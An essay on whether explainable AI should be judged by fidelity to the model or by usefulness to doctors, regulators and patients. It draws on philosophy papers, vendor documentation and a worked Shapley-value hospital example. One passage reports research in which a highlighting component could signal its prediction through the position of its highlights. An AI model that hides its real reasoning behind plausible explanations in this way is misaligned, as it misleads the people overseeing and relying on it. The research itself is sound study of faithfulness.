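# Whether explainable AI can be judged by the model alone when it is sold for medical and regulatory decisions

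## What explainable AI produces and what it is sold to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field and a set of software tools for producing human-readable accounts of how an AI model reaches its outputs. Such an account might show a doctor which test results raised a patient's risk score, or tell a loan applicant what income would have led to approval. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to a US military research project, but the work is much older. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had a substantial component for explaining its advice.

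Researchers disagree about how to judge explanations of AI models. On the model-centred view, an explanation is good if it describes the model correctly, whoever receives it. On the user-centred view, it is good if a particular recipient, such as a clinician, patient or auditor, can use it for a particular purpose. Companies sell explanation tools to hospitals and lenders to build trust, speed up adoption and satisfy the law, including the "right to explanation", which entitles people affected by an automated decision to learn how it was made. The dispute is over whether selling explanations for these purposes changes the standard, or whether describing the model correctly remains the only test.

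### Why the models are opaque

MYCIN could explain its advice because people had written its rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme on the subject, describes early AI systems as drawing logical inferences over symbols that a person could more or less read. These systems could therefore print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and broke easily in real conditions. Machine learning did better by extracting patterns from data, but the resulting systems were harder for people to understand.

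A neural network, the most important case, passes its inputs through many layers, each of which multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions or billions, until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers don't choose the individual weights, which have no labels such as "kidney failure" or "missed payment". The owner of the model can therefore inspect every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, describe this as the black box problem, in which even a network's engineers cannot always explain a specific output. Lakshmanan (2021), in *Why you need to explain machine learning models*, a post for Google's cloud business, concedes that a full step-by-step account of a deep network can be "close to impossible".

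This matters more because a model can be accurate for unsound reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026) describes models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays by picking up the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can score well on test images but fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

One broad response is to build an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow its full calculation. An example is a scorecard that gives three points for a recent hospital admission and two for being over 75. The other response is post-hoc explanation, which explains a trained model that people cannot read directly. The explanation usually comes from a second algorithm that probes the first, and Martens and colleagues find some irony in explaining one complex system with another. The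 second algorithm can also misrepresent the first, a risk that hardly arises with a scorecard because the scorecard itself is the explanation.

One reason not to always use the scorecard is a possible loss of accuracy. In 2016 DARPA saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with the most accurate techniques often the least explainable. Durak and colleagues report that researchers increasingly contest this trade-off, but that post-hoc methods still dominate clinical practice because so many of the radiology tools now in use are black boxes.

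### One prediction, explained in several ways

In an invented case, a hospital uses clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. The model estimates the chance that a patient will return as an emergency within 30 days of going home. Its average estimate is 10%, but for one patient it is 34%.

A feature attribution is a set of numbers for how much each input contributed to one output. Here it divides the 24 points between the patient and the average:

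- three admissions in the past year: +14
- poor kidney function: +8
- age: +2

The scores in an explanation add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a reference case, called the baseline. Some methods guarantee this mathematically, and Durak and colleagues give Integrated Gradients as an example.

Dividing the sum among the features requires a rule, and the most popular one comes from game theory. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes it as treating each feature as a "player" and sharing out credit for the result. Suppose the model gives 20% when the software feeds it only the patient's admissions and fills in the other facts from patients in general. With only the kidney result it gives 14%, and with both it gives 32%. Age adds 2 points in every combination. The admissions add 10 points if they go in before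 the kidney result (from 10% to 20%) and 18 if they go in after it (from 14% to 32%), so they get the average, 14. The kidney result adds 4 points or 12, depending on the order, so it gets 8. These averages over all possible orders are Shapley values, and SHAP is the best-known software for estimating them.

The two facts together raise the risk by 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the rule splits those 8 points equally between them. The "+14" is correct, but a doctor who reads "+14 for admissions" is unlikely to guess that 4 of the 14 points depend on the kidneys.

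Three features can be added in six orders, but twenty can be added in more than two quintillion, so software samples only some of the orders. Martens and colleagues point out that two SHAP runs on the same model, with different random seeds, can identify different features as important. The results also depend on the baseline. With an average heart-failure patient as the baseline, at, say, 25%, there would be only 9 points to share out, and the kidney entry might vanish if most such patients have poor kidneys. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns customers that attributions may change significantly with the baseline. Amazon Web Services' *Model Explainability* says the baseline matters because people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, and they differ in what they had expected.

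A saliency map applies the same idea to an image. If the hospital's model read chest X-rays, each pixel would be an input, and a table of a million contributions would be too long to read, so the software shows them as a heat map over the image. One common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the predicted class through the network to estimate which regions contributed most. Another, LIME, hides patches of the image and records how the output changes. Because the methods define importance differently, they can highlight different places for the same prediction. Durak and colleagues advise radiologists against simply choosing the map that fits their clinical intuition. The most readable map is not always the right one either. Google Cloud itself says that its XRAI method produces smoother and more readable heat maps than Integrated Gradients but does not work well on X-rays.

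A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. If the invented patient had had one admission last year instead of three, the model would have given 18%, below the 20% at which the hospital arranges a home visit. This method avoids dividing credit among the inputs, but someone has to choose which counterfactual to report, because many are true of any one prediction. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant true things about how the model treated income, job tenure and loan size, but withholds the fact that it would have approved a man.

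### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its recipient, whether or not it is true. Durak and colleagues stress that a clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but that faithfulness has to be checked against the model. In the user-centred view, an explanation is useful if the recipient does some task better with it than without it.

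Suppose, in the hospital case, that the 14 points come from the hour at which someone ordered a blood test, because staff order tests at night for patients who already look ill. An attribution that reports this is faithful to the model, but most doctors would find it absurd. It is still very useful to the engineer, because it reveals a shortcut of the same sort as the chest drain.

Suppose the same model's screen instead credits the 14 points to past admissions. The doctor accepts this explanation, which is plausible but false. Nobody could tell it from a true one by inspection alone, which is why Durak and colleagues think this error is probably the more worrying of the two. It need not come from bad faith, since a post-hoc method can approximate the model badly. But DARPA's call did suggest, among many other ideas, that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations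 of a system's reasoning, which could produce false explanations of this kind.

An explanation can also be faithful and plausible and still not help the reader. Even if the original split of +14, +8 and +2 is right, the doctor still has to decide whether to keep the patient another night. She already knew about the admissions and the kidneys. She cannot tell from the numbers whether 34% is accurate for this patient. She also cannot tell whether treating the kidneys would lower the risk, because an attribution describes what the model uses, not what causes illness. Google Cloud makes the same point to its customers, and adds that attributions alone do not show whether a model is fair or of sound quality.

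A note that reads "high risk, mainly because of repeated admissions" is less faithful than the full calculation because it leaves out the interaction with the kidneys. A discharge nurse might still find it more useful if it prompts her to find out why the patient keeps coming back.

### Who receives explanations

The doctor, the engineer and the nurse want different explanations of the same 34% figure. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the recipients of explanations into four groups by what they know and what they are trying to do. The questions in the last column of the table below come from the invented case.

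| Recipient | Goal | A question about the 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (researchers, engineers) | Analyse, debug and improve the model | Is it relying on a shortcut? |
| Operators (doctors, bankers) | Use the output in a decision | Should this patient stay another night? |
| Validators (auditors, compliance officers) | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance | Does it misjudge some groups of patients? |
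| Subjects (patients, customers) | Understand, contest or come to trust the decision | Why this result, and how can I object? |

Dhar and colleagues match SHAP and LIME to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects. Much current practice fits poorly with these matches. Martens and colleagues list a SHAP chart sent to a lay person as the reason for a refused loan among their examples of a bad explanation.

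The table has no row for the buyer. In a hospital, the person who signs the contract is often a manager, who may never read an explanation of a single case but needs staff to accept the system. Martens and colleagues do include managers, and note that managers' need to build trust can conflict with regulators' and auditors' demand for formal documentation. They list five purposes for explanations. The first is to increase acceptance and the likelihood of adoption, and the third is to find erroneous reasoning. So the link between explaining and persuading comes from within the field, not from salespeople.

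### What the funders and suppliers promise

DARPA's explainable AI programme had a user-centred standard from the start, although that standard also included a measurement of the model. The 2016 call set the goal of enabling end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These users were people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. DARPA asked for more explainable models, for interfaces, and for research on the psychology of explanation. In its testing plan, users would carry out tasks with the explained system, and an evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how far the explanations helped people understand and manage the system. The evaluator would also run existing techniques with a basic interface as a comparison.

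The word "appropriately" matters in that goal because appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A good explanation of a bad model should therefore make people trust it less. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues on the research that ran from 2017 to 2021, omits the qualifier when it summarises the goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems. DARPA also had customers outside the military in mind. Its programme web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes a final library of software tools for transition into "defense or commercial applications".

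Commercial suppliers mostly promise that explainable AI will increase trust. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) defines XAI as methods that let people "comprehend and trust" the output of machine learning. IBM tells businesses that explainability will bring models into production rapidly and reduce compliance, legal and reputational risk, and it names healthcare, lending and criminal justice as uses. IBM also warns organisations not to trust models blindly, and repeats DARPA's sentence about the need for "future warfighters" to "appropriately trust" AI. But it also writes that many people do not trust AI and need to learn to, which treats distrust as the problem however good or bad the model is.

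Google's Lakshmanan called explainable AI "essential to widespread AI adoption" and listed increased trust first among its benefits, illustrated with a heat map on an X-ray of a fracture. The support offered for the link with trust is a PwC survey in which 82% of chief executives said that AI-based decisions must be explainable to be trusted. The survey is evidence of what buyers believe, but it does not show that heat maps help anyone trust the right predictions. Google Cloud's current documentation is more restrained, and lists building "confidence" alongside finding a model's errors. But one of its examples makes a fairly bold promise about clinical behaviour. In it, a doctor sees that every similar past case was flu and can accept the model's diagnosis of flu "without having to take a closer look".

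Other suppliers give compliance more prominence. Amazon offered its explanation product, SageMaker Clarify, for "meeting regulatory requirements, building trust in the model" and debugging. Clarify uses SHAP to produce its explanations, but AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* says the tool can also generate reports for compliance teams and external regulators, and mentions explanations for loan officers and customers. The credit-scoring company FICO responded to a December 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court with *CJEU Ruling Highlights the Need for Explainability in Analytics*, which presents its explainable AI toolkit as part of complying with European data protection law. FICO's *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Explainable* also advertises "seamless and automated regulatory audit compliance support".

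Pages like these are good evidence of what suppliers promise, but they give almost no reason to think the promises hold. The promises also differ in kind, since debugging concerns the model, trust concerns the people who use it, and compliance depends on what a regulator or court will accept.

### A field, a method or a product

Whether explainable AI can be judged by the model alone depends on what "explainable AI" means. It may mean the research field. A proof of a new property of Shapley values is a mathematical claim, and it would be strange to require a trial with nurses before accepting it. It would be more reasonable to expect such trials from the field as a whole, because DARPA funded much of it to help users.

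"Explainable AI" can also mean a method, such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. The same calculation can help an engineer find a shortcut the model has learned and can also appear in a letter to a patient. Given a fixed model, baseline and set of inputs, the correct Shapley values do not depend on who reads them. It is less clear whether anyone can choose the baseline without knowing the reader's question, and much of the philosophical dispute depends on the answer.

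Explainable AI may also mean a product, which combines a method with an interface and a set of promises to a buyer. The model-centred view is hardest to defend here, because if a supplier promises that doctors will trust its system appropriately, or that a bank will pass its audit, no measurement of the model alone can confirm it. A defender of the view can reply that this is a complaint about advertising, not the explanation itself. The reply has some force, since a method can be used without the product built on it. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS's *Clarify availability change* points them to the SHAP library, which Amazon had used to build Clarify. With the same settings, the library would still split the patient's 24 points into 14, 8 and 2, give or take some sampling error.

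## The case for judging explanations only by the model

The case for the model-centred view starts from the fact that the correct split into 14, 8 and 2 points is the same for every reader. Few researchers hold this view without qualification, so its strongest version has to combine arguments from people who disagree about much else, including some who think the recipient matters.

### Truth does not depend on the reader

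The simplest argument has three premises:

- Premise 1: An explanation of a model's output is a description of how the model produced it.
- Premise 2: Whether that description is true depends on the model, not on who reads it.
- Premise 3: An explanation is good if, and only if, the description is true.
- Conclusion: Whether an explanation is good does not depend on who reads it.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend the first two premises. What makes something an explanation, they write, is "whether it accurately maps onto the world", and not whether it produces understanding. They complain that AI researchers have reinvented a concept that philosophers of science have been refining since the 1940s, and they apply four standard accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks:

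- The deductive-nomological account explains an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. A steel ball rolls because magnetic fields attract iron and someone has brought a magnet close.
- The inductive-statistical account uses a statistical law that makes the event more probable, as a mutated gene does for breast cancer.
- The causal-mechanical account traces the processes and interactions that led to the event.
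- The new mechanist account describes parts and their activities, like a textbook diagram of how a cell makes protein.

Their test case is a network that grades breast density on mammograms and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinical setting. To explain one grade deductively, they would list every weight in the network, the connections between its nodes, and the numbers that encode the image. They would then add the rule that the network outputs the most probable category, and derive the grade by arithmetic.

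A network of this type has about 11 million weights, and no radiologist could follow the deduction. Erasmus and colleagues reply that it is still a deduction, however long. Their "indefeasibility thesis" holds that adding complexity to an explanation makes it harder to understand but does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They treat understanding as a separate matter. It requires having an explanation, but people often have explanations they do not yet understand, as students do.

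Premise 3 gets no such support, because Erasmus and colleagues say that their thesis is not about how good an explanation is, and they allow that a hugely complex one may be bad. A defender of the model-centred view has to add that brevity and clarity are virtues of the presentation rather than of the explanation itself, just as a diagnosis written in Latin is no less correct. Most of the dispute with the user-centred view is about whether this claim is right.

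Premise 1 also assumes that there is a fact to find, and not every explanation method is built on that assumption. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they treat explanations as existing independently of human minds. The simplest method, which computes how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, does. Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a baseline, and Mattioli and colleagues class it as "postmodern". They conclude that medical researchers who believe they are describing a reality outside the mind should choose methods that share this assumption.

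### Páez's objection

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since something always did. It is false if it means that someone can always write down a true account. Páez gives four reasons:

- Laws have to be general, as the philosopher Carl Hempel insisted when he developed the deductive account, but a list of one network's weights is a heap of particular facts.
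- Nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would perform equally well.
- Talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because what passes between the nodes is numbers.
- Even with all the weights in view, nobody could make sense of how the inputs lead to the output, since the effect of each input depends on all the others.

The point about verification is the weakest. It is true that training data rarely single out one setting of the weights. But training ends with one particular setting, stored in a file that the model's owner can open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this as their starting point. They note that researchers know a network's weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter the network at any stage of its calculation. (Outsiders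 studying a secret commercial model have none of these advantages, but that is a problem of access.)

The ability to intervene also weakens the objection about causes. On one prominent philosophical account, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that bears on Y, reliably changes Y. A researcher can change a value inside a network in this way. Erasmus and colleagues avoided this account because it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and Páez wonders why they did not use it. A defender could adopt the account's test for causes without its other requirements for explanations.

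Páez's argument about laws is stronger, though the same chapter elsewhere describes trained models as "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many possible inputs. Prasetya (2022) adds that networks are not explainable on a fifth standard account, the unificationist one, under which an explanation must bring many different phenomena under a single scheme. So it seems too strong to claim that networks fit the philosophers' accounts as well as any natural phenomenon does. The model-centred view can still hold without that claim, because it requires only a true description from which the output follows, and the weights and the input provide one.

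The remaining complaint is that nobody could make sense of the description. Erasmus and colleagues already accept this and class it as a failure of understanding. Páez accepts that a true description of the model exists, but calls it "forever inaccessible to human subjects". Since the weights are available in a file, "inaccessible" can only mean that people cannot understand the description, and Páez seems to be right about that.

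### People reward what persuades them

Another argument concerns measurement. Even someone who cares about users might want to keep them out of any test of faithfulness:

- Premise 1: An explanation can convince people without matching the model, and match the model without convincing anyone.
- Premise 2: People who see an explanation can judge only how convincing it is.
- Premise 3: Developers who work towards a score end up with methods that do well on that score.
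- Conclusion: If the score is human approval, developers will end up with persuasive explanations, and nobody will know whether they are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this case in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models. They noted that many researchers did not say in their papers whether they were measuring faithfulness or plausibility, and that some confused the two. They support the second premise by arguing that "humans cannot judge if an interpretation is faithful or not", because people who already understood the model would not need the interpretation.

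They also reject comparing an explanation with an expert's own answer. Some models detect a collapsed lung from the presence of a chest drain. A faithful heat map for such a model would highlight the drain, so it would be judged wrong if compared with a radiologist's outline of the lung.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging explanations by whether people make better decisions with them than without them. They imagine a system that colours words in a text to show which ones mattered, but it colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking colourings and distrust the silly ones, so their decisions improve, although every colouring is false. In their view, better decisions therefore show only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct outputs.

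Some tests of explanations don't involve people. One is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes, although it is disputed whether faithfulness is defined clearly enough for such tests to measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead.

Some developers have relied on how explanations look. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a popular heat-map method, and Mattioli and colleagues find that most of the experiments in the paper that introduced it were meant to show the visual quality of its maps.

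The argument is strong, but its conclusion is narrower than the model-centred view. It rules out user tests as evidence of faithfulness, without showing that faithfulness is the only thing worth testing. Jacovi and Goldberg say that measuring usefulness is important for some purposes, and the people in their imaginary experiment did make better decisions.

### Understanding models as a science

If a botanist describes correctly how a moss reproduces, nobody asks whether gardeners found the description helpful. Some researchers think about neural networks in the same way:

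- Premise 1: Trained networks contain mechanisms that nobody designed, and discovering them is a scientific task.
- Premise 2: In basic science a result counts if it is true and adds to understanding, whether or not anyone has a use for it.
- Conclusion: A correct account of a network's mechanism is a good result even if no doctor or loan applicant ever uses it.

This describes mechanistic interpretability fairly well. The field tries to work out the algorithms that networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a "strange science" because its objects are man-made and mathematical, but researchers have to study them by experiment, as naturalists would. Much earlier work explained a model's results to help with a task such as medical diagnosis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead want to explain the network itself, and for them "the application domain is of secondary interest". In *Explaining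 AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook likewise want AI researchers to borrow strategies of discovery from the life sciences to learn how a system works as a whole.

Judging explanations only by the model sets a stricter standard than agreement on outputs. Two calculators can both give 42 for six times seven, one by adding up seven sixes and the other by looking the answer up in a table. An explanation of the first would predict every answer the second gives but be wrong about how the second works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's internal values layer by layer.

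Premise 2 is harder to defend, partly because these authors do not fully accept it. Kästner and Crook want to understand whole systems because society needs safe AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the ideal of a value-free science, and compare their field to climate science or public health rather than theoretical physics. They think researchers' purposes affect both what they study and how much evidence they demand. A defender can reply that even if purposes determine which question researchers ask, the answer depends on the network, which is plausible for a claim such as "these nodes detect edges". It is less clear whether this defence also covers research motivated and funded by medicine.

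### Explanations that are only approximately true

Most products on sale seem to fail a standard of pure correctness. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear formula to a black-box model's outputs on altered copies of an input, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which features mattered, but the model's own calculation is more complex, and the two sometimes give different results.

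Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this complaint the rationalisation objection and states it in its strongest form. The objection is that post-hoc explanations compute a different function from the original model and match its outputs imperfectly, that an explanation with both defects probably gives no significant understanding, and that post-hoc explanations therefore give none. Fleisher accepts that post-hoc explanations have both defects, since a simple formula that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, but denies that the defects prevent understanding.

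Like explanations of AI systems, respected scientific models contain falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed unlucky neighbours. These deliberate falsehoods make the models simple enough to grasp, show which factors make little difference, and isolate one pattern among many. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods do the same. When LIME greys out most of a photograph, it falsely gives those areas no influence at all, which draws attention to the areas that matter. In one well-known case, it revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

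This answers the objection in principle, and Fleisher claims no more than that. It does not show that any particular heat map is reliable, and Fleisher acknowledges that methods such as LIME and SHAP can disagree. It also does not defend the model-centred view, because Fleisher defines explainability relative to a given stakeholder and approves of LIME's neglect of large changes to the input on the grounds that small changes are the ones a loan applicant can make.

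Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for scientific research. People rely on human experts whose judgement has proved reliable, even though those experts often attend to different things from the ones they later report. Oh would accept post-hoc explanations on similar terms, as true within stated limits, and excludes methods that do no better than random. In this exploratory use, a feature attribution from a diagnostic model may suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which researchers then check against biological evidence. Such an explanation has to fit the disease as well as the model, so Oh does not accept fidelity to the model as the only measure.

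### Uses that nobody foresaw

The most practical argument for the view is about time:

- Premise 1: Nobody can list in advance everything that people will want from an explanation.
- Premise 2: People can adapt a correct description to a new purpose, but a false one will mislead them whenever the purpose depends on how the model works.
- Conclusion: Developers should aim for correctness and leave the adapting until later.

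Erasmus and colleagues call adapting an explanation "interpretation", which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Someone might narrow an explanation to a single patient, replace the network with a simpler function that behaves similarly, or replace an unexplained variable with a description such as "radiologically white tissue". The doctor's summary and the engineer's report are then two versions of one explanation.

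In the invented hospital, suppose again that the 14 points come from the hour of the blood test, and that the hospital has stored every explanation for its doctors. Two years later it moves all routine tests to the morning. An engineer can tell from faithful explanations that the risk scores are about to change. But if the supplier has tuned the explanations to what doctors find convincing, they show past admissions as the source of the points, and the engineer gets no warning. Fleisher gives a similar example of a lender that tells an applicant his income was too low. If the decision was based on something else, the lender has failed to respect any right the applicant has to an explanation. But Fleisher adds that the lender also fails to respect that right if the applicant cannot understand the reason.

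The weak point in this argument is that only a complete description serves every use. Any shorter description leaves something out, so its writer has to guess which uses will matter. For example, the split of 14, 8 and 2 leaves out the interaction between the admissions and the kidneys. The full list of weights avoids the guess but is unreadable.

### What a defender has to concede

A true description may therefore be useless to the person who receives it. Mattioli and colleagues observe that the whole model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but that no human could understand it. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a radiologist may not understand what an engineer understands.

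Another obstacle is that an explanation can count as faithful and still mislead its reader. Within months of their opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They examined systems in which one component highlights some words of a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers counted the highlights as faithful because the second component provably saw nothing else. But the first component could make the prediction itself and signal it through its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of a positive review and the end of a negative one. The reader would then look for reasons in the highlighted words, even though their meaning played no part in the second component's prediction.

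To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the text. On a task of sorting news by topic, it guessed one system's decisions correctly 41% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. That does not prove that the system used such a code, but the accepted definition of faithfulness did not rule it out. They proposed requiring that a faithful explanation also behave as its readers will expect, which put human expectations into the definition even though they had argued for keeping human judgement out of the measurement.

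Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede more broadly that the best explanation depends on the concepts its interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who only wants to steer a model roughly may accept less precision than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

A defender can still argue that being helpful doesn't make a false account of the model true. But the hospital has to choose which of many true accounts of the 34% to show the doctor, and it can't make that choice by truth alone.

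## The case for judging explanations by what people can do with them

On the user-centred view, the choice among true accounts of a model depends on what the recipient is trying to do. Some defenders are philosophers who start from what it means to understand something. Others start from decision theory and measure how much an explanation improves people's choices. Most of them want explanations to be faithful to the model but deny that faithfulness is enough.

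### Understanding as the goal

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), argued that researchers should aim directly at a person's understanding of a model rather than look for explanations in the traditional philosophical sense. People often understand things through representations that are partly false. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but passengers can plan a journey with it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. It would be useless to someone digging a new tunnel. How accurate a representation has to be depends on what its users want it for.

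Páez considers the ability to answer what-if questions one sign of understanding. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is warming, but he doesn't understand why if he has no idea what stopping all human activity would do to temperatures.

The invented hospital patient shows how demanding this test is. Suppose the doctor wants to know what the model would have predicted without the kidney result. The attribution gives the kidneys 8 points, so she subtracts 8 from 34 and gets 26%. The right answer is 22%, because the admissions entry also contains 4 points that depend on the kidneys. The attribution is correct by its own definition, but it naturally leads her to the wrong answer.

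Páez doubts that people can get this kind of understanding by changing the inputs and watching the output, since they would be generalising from a few trials. They need some grasp of how the whole model works, perhaps through a simpler model that approximates it. The simpler model should fit the original well, come with a clear statement of its limits, and be understandable to its intended users. How much time users have also matters, but Páez found that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people needed to understand the simpler model.

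Páez relaxes the demand for truth but does not drop it. The first requirement for a simplified model is still to be as faithful as possible, and Páez warns against misleadingly simple explanations that could lead to dangerous actions.

### One model and three purposes

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a medical AI system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for a given purpose. They argue that comparing how explainable two systems are has no well-defined meaning unless the audience and purpose are specified.

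The purposes come from the conversation in which someone claims that a system is explainable, and they need not be the audience's own. A regulator can therefore insist that patients should be able to challenge a decision, even if few patients have asked to. People may disagree about which purposes matter, and Nyrup and Robinson want them to argue about that openly rather than through a dispute over the word "explainable".

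Their main example is a model from a Beijing military hospital that predicts whether patients with severe disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on patients it had not been trained on, including some from another city. The model is a simple linear formula with nine inputs, which describe the patient's history and activity in known brain areas. Its developers called it interpretable, and on the model-centred view there seems to be little left to explain.

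Nyrup and Robinson consider three uses of this model:

- **Further research.** Neuroscientists can compare the formula with earlier findings about the same brain areas. For them the model is highly explainable.
- **Deployment at a new hospital.** A physician has to judge whether the same correlations will hold among different patients. Activity in one of the important brain networks also varies with depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation, and nobody knows how far such differences would upset the predictions. For this purpose the model is not fully explainable.
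- **Treating a patient.** Suppose a blood test suggests recovery and the model predicts none. The doctor needs to know whether the test and the model pick up the same biological process, because two signs of one process are weaker evidence than two independent signs. Here too the model is not fully explainable, and formal knowledge may not be enough without experience of using it.

The formula is the same in all three cases. The physicians lack knowledge about the brain, which a better description of the formula would not supply. A defender of the model-centred view could reply that they need neuroscience, not an explanation of the model. Nyrup and Robinson allow for this reply, since they don't claim that the missing information would be an explanation *of* the system. But the example shows that a perfectly faithful and readable account can leave a doctor unable to use a prediction well.

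### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) opens with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it has explained anything. Both may have read it correctly, but they were trying to answer different questions.

The psychological version of this point is associated with Tim Miller, whose 2019 survey brought social science findings into explainable AI. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) summarises Miller as arguing that human explanation is contrastive, selective and social, and that the field often overlooks this in favour of complete accounts of the model.

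A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?", which is why attributions need a baseline, such as the average risk of 10%. Páez adds that researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactuals. The answer to "why 34% rather than 10%?" must be a fact about the actual case, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that has not happened.

People explain selectively, mentioning one or two causes out of many. A passenger who asks why the train is late wants to hear about the broken signal, not the history of the timetable. Explanation is also social, and a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. The hospital doctor already knew about the admissions and the kidneys, so a colleague would probably not have started with them.

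These claims about how people explain things make it unlikely that a complete list of contributions will answer the question a clinician has in mind. It doesn't follow that software should imitate people, since a selective explanation can leave out the fact that mattered. Páez endorses a complaint by Miller and two co-authors that AI researchers tend to build explanations for themselves, which the three called "the inmates running the asylum".

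Kathirgamanathan and colleagues presented an interface that shows three attribution methods beside the model's decision rules, so that users can see where they conflict. Three specialists tested it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble than the other two connecting the rules to the attributions. A test with three people can't establish much, but this difference is what we would expect on the user-centred view.

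### Methods without a purpose

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) contains the sharpest version of the complaint that researchers serve themselves. It describes a typical paper in the field, which begins by observing that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust, transparency or finding bugs. The paper then presents some theorems, an implementation, and attractive pictures that look as the reader would expect. Finally, it shows the new method beating its rivals on a benchmark that the method's inventors created, but it never establishes what anyone could use the pictures for.

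Freiesleben and König accept that a method can serve several purposes, but they think its inventors should show, or at least clearly motivate, how it serves one. If they can't think of any situation where it would help a recipient, they should "trash the technique". Freiesleben and König reject the argument that explaining models is a basic science which needs no application. They reply that researchers have no widely accepted definition of explainability, and that until they have one, only a purpose connects their methods with the real world. Their reply is stronger against new kinds of heat map than against mechanistic interpretability, which at least studies something definite, the algorithm a network has learned.

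A single best method is also unlikely, because purposes conflict. Suppose a lender's model has refused an older applicant partly because of her age. A counterfactual that mentions her age and one that leaves it out can both be true of the model. The one that mentions it won't help her get the loan next time, since she can't become younger, but it may be the most important thing the lender could tell her if she wants to challenge the decision as discriminatory.

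*Explanation for Whom?* proposes a single record of each decision, rather than a separate explanation for each audience. The record would answer several legitimate questions and show where the answers differ. That would make it harder for the lender to give the applicant only the convenient counterfactual, although somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate.

Knowing the purpose of an explanation method also helps researchers measure how well it works. Most machine-learning benchmarks compare a model's answers with known correct ones, but researchers have no agreed set of correct explanations. Freiesleben and König argue that a purpose partly makes up for this. If a method is for debugging, its inventors can test whether developers find bugs with it. If it is for estimating some quantity, they can measure its speed and accuracy without involving any users. For this reason,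 Freiesleben and König reject the idea that every paper needs a study with human participants. The question of what counts as an explanation comes first, because there are too many possible explanations to search by experiment alone.

### An explanation as help with a decision

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that anyone who proposes a new explanation method should name the decisions it is meant to improve and say how people would use it to improve them. They use statistical decision theory to formalize each use as a decision problem.

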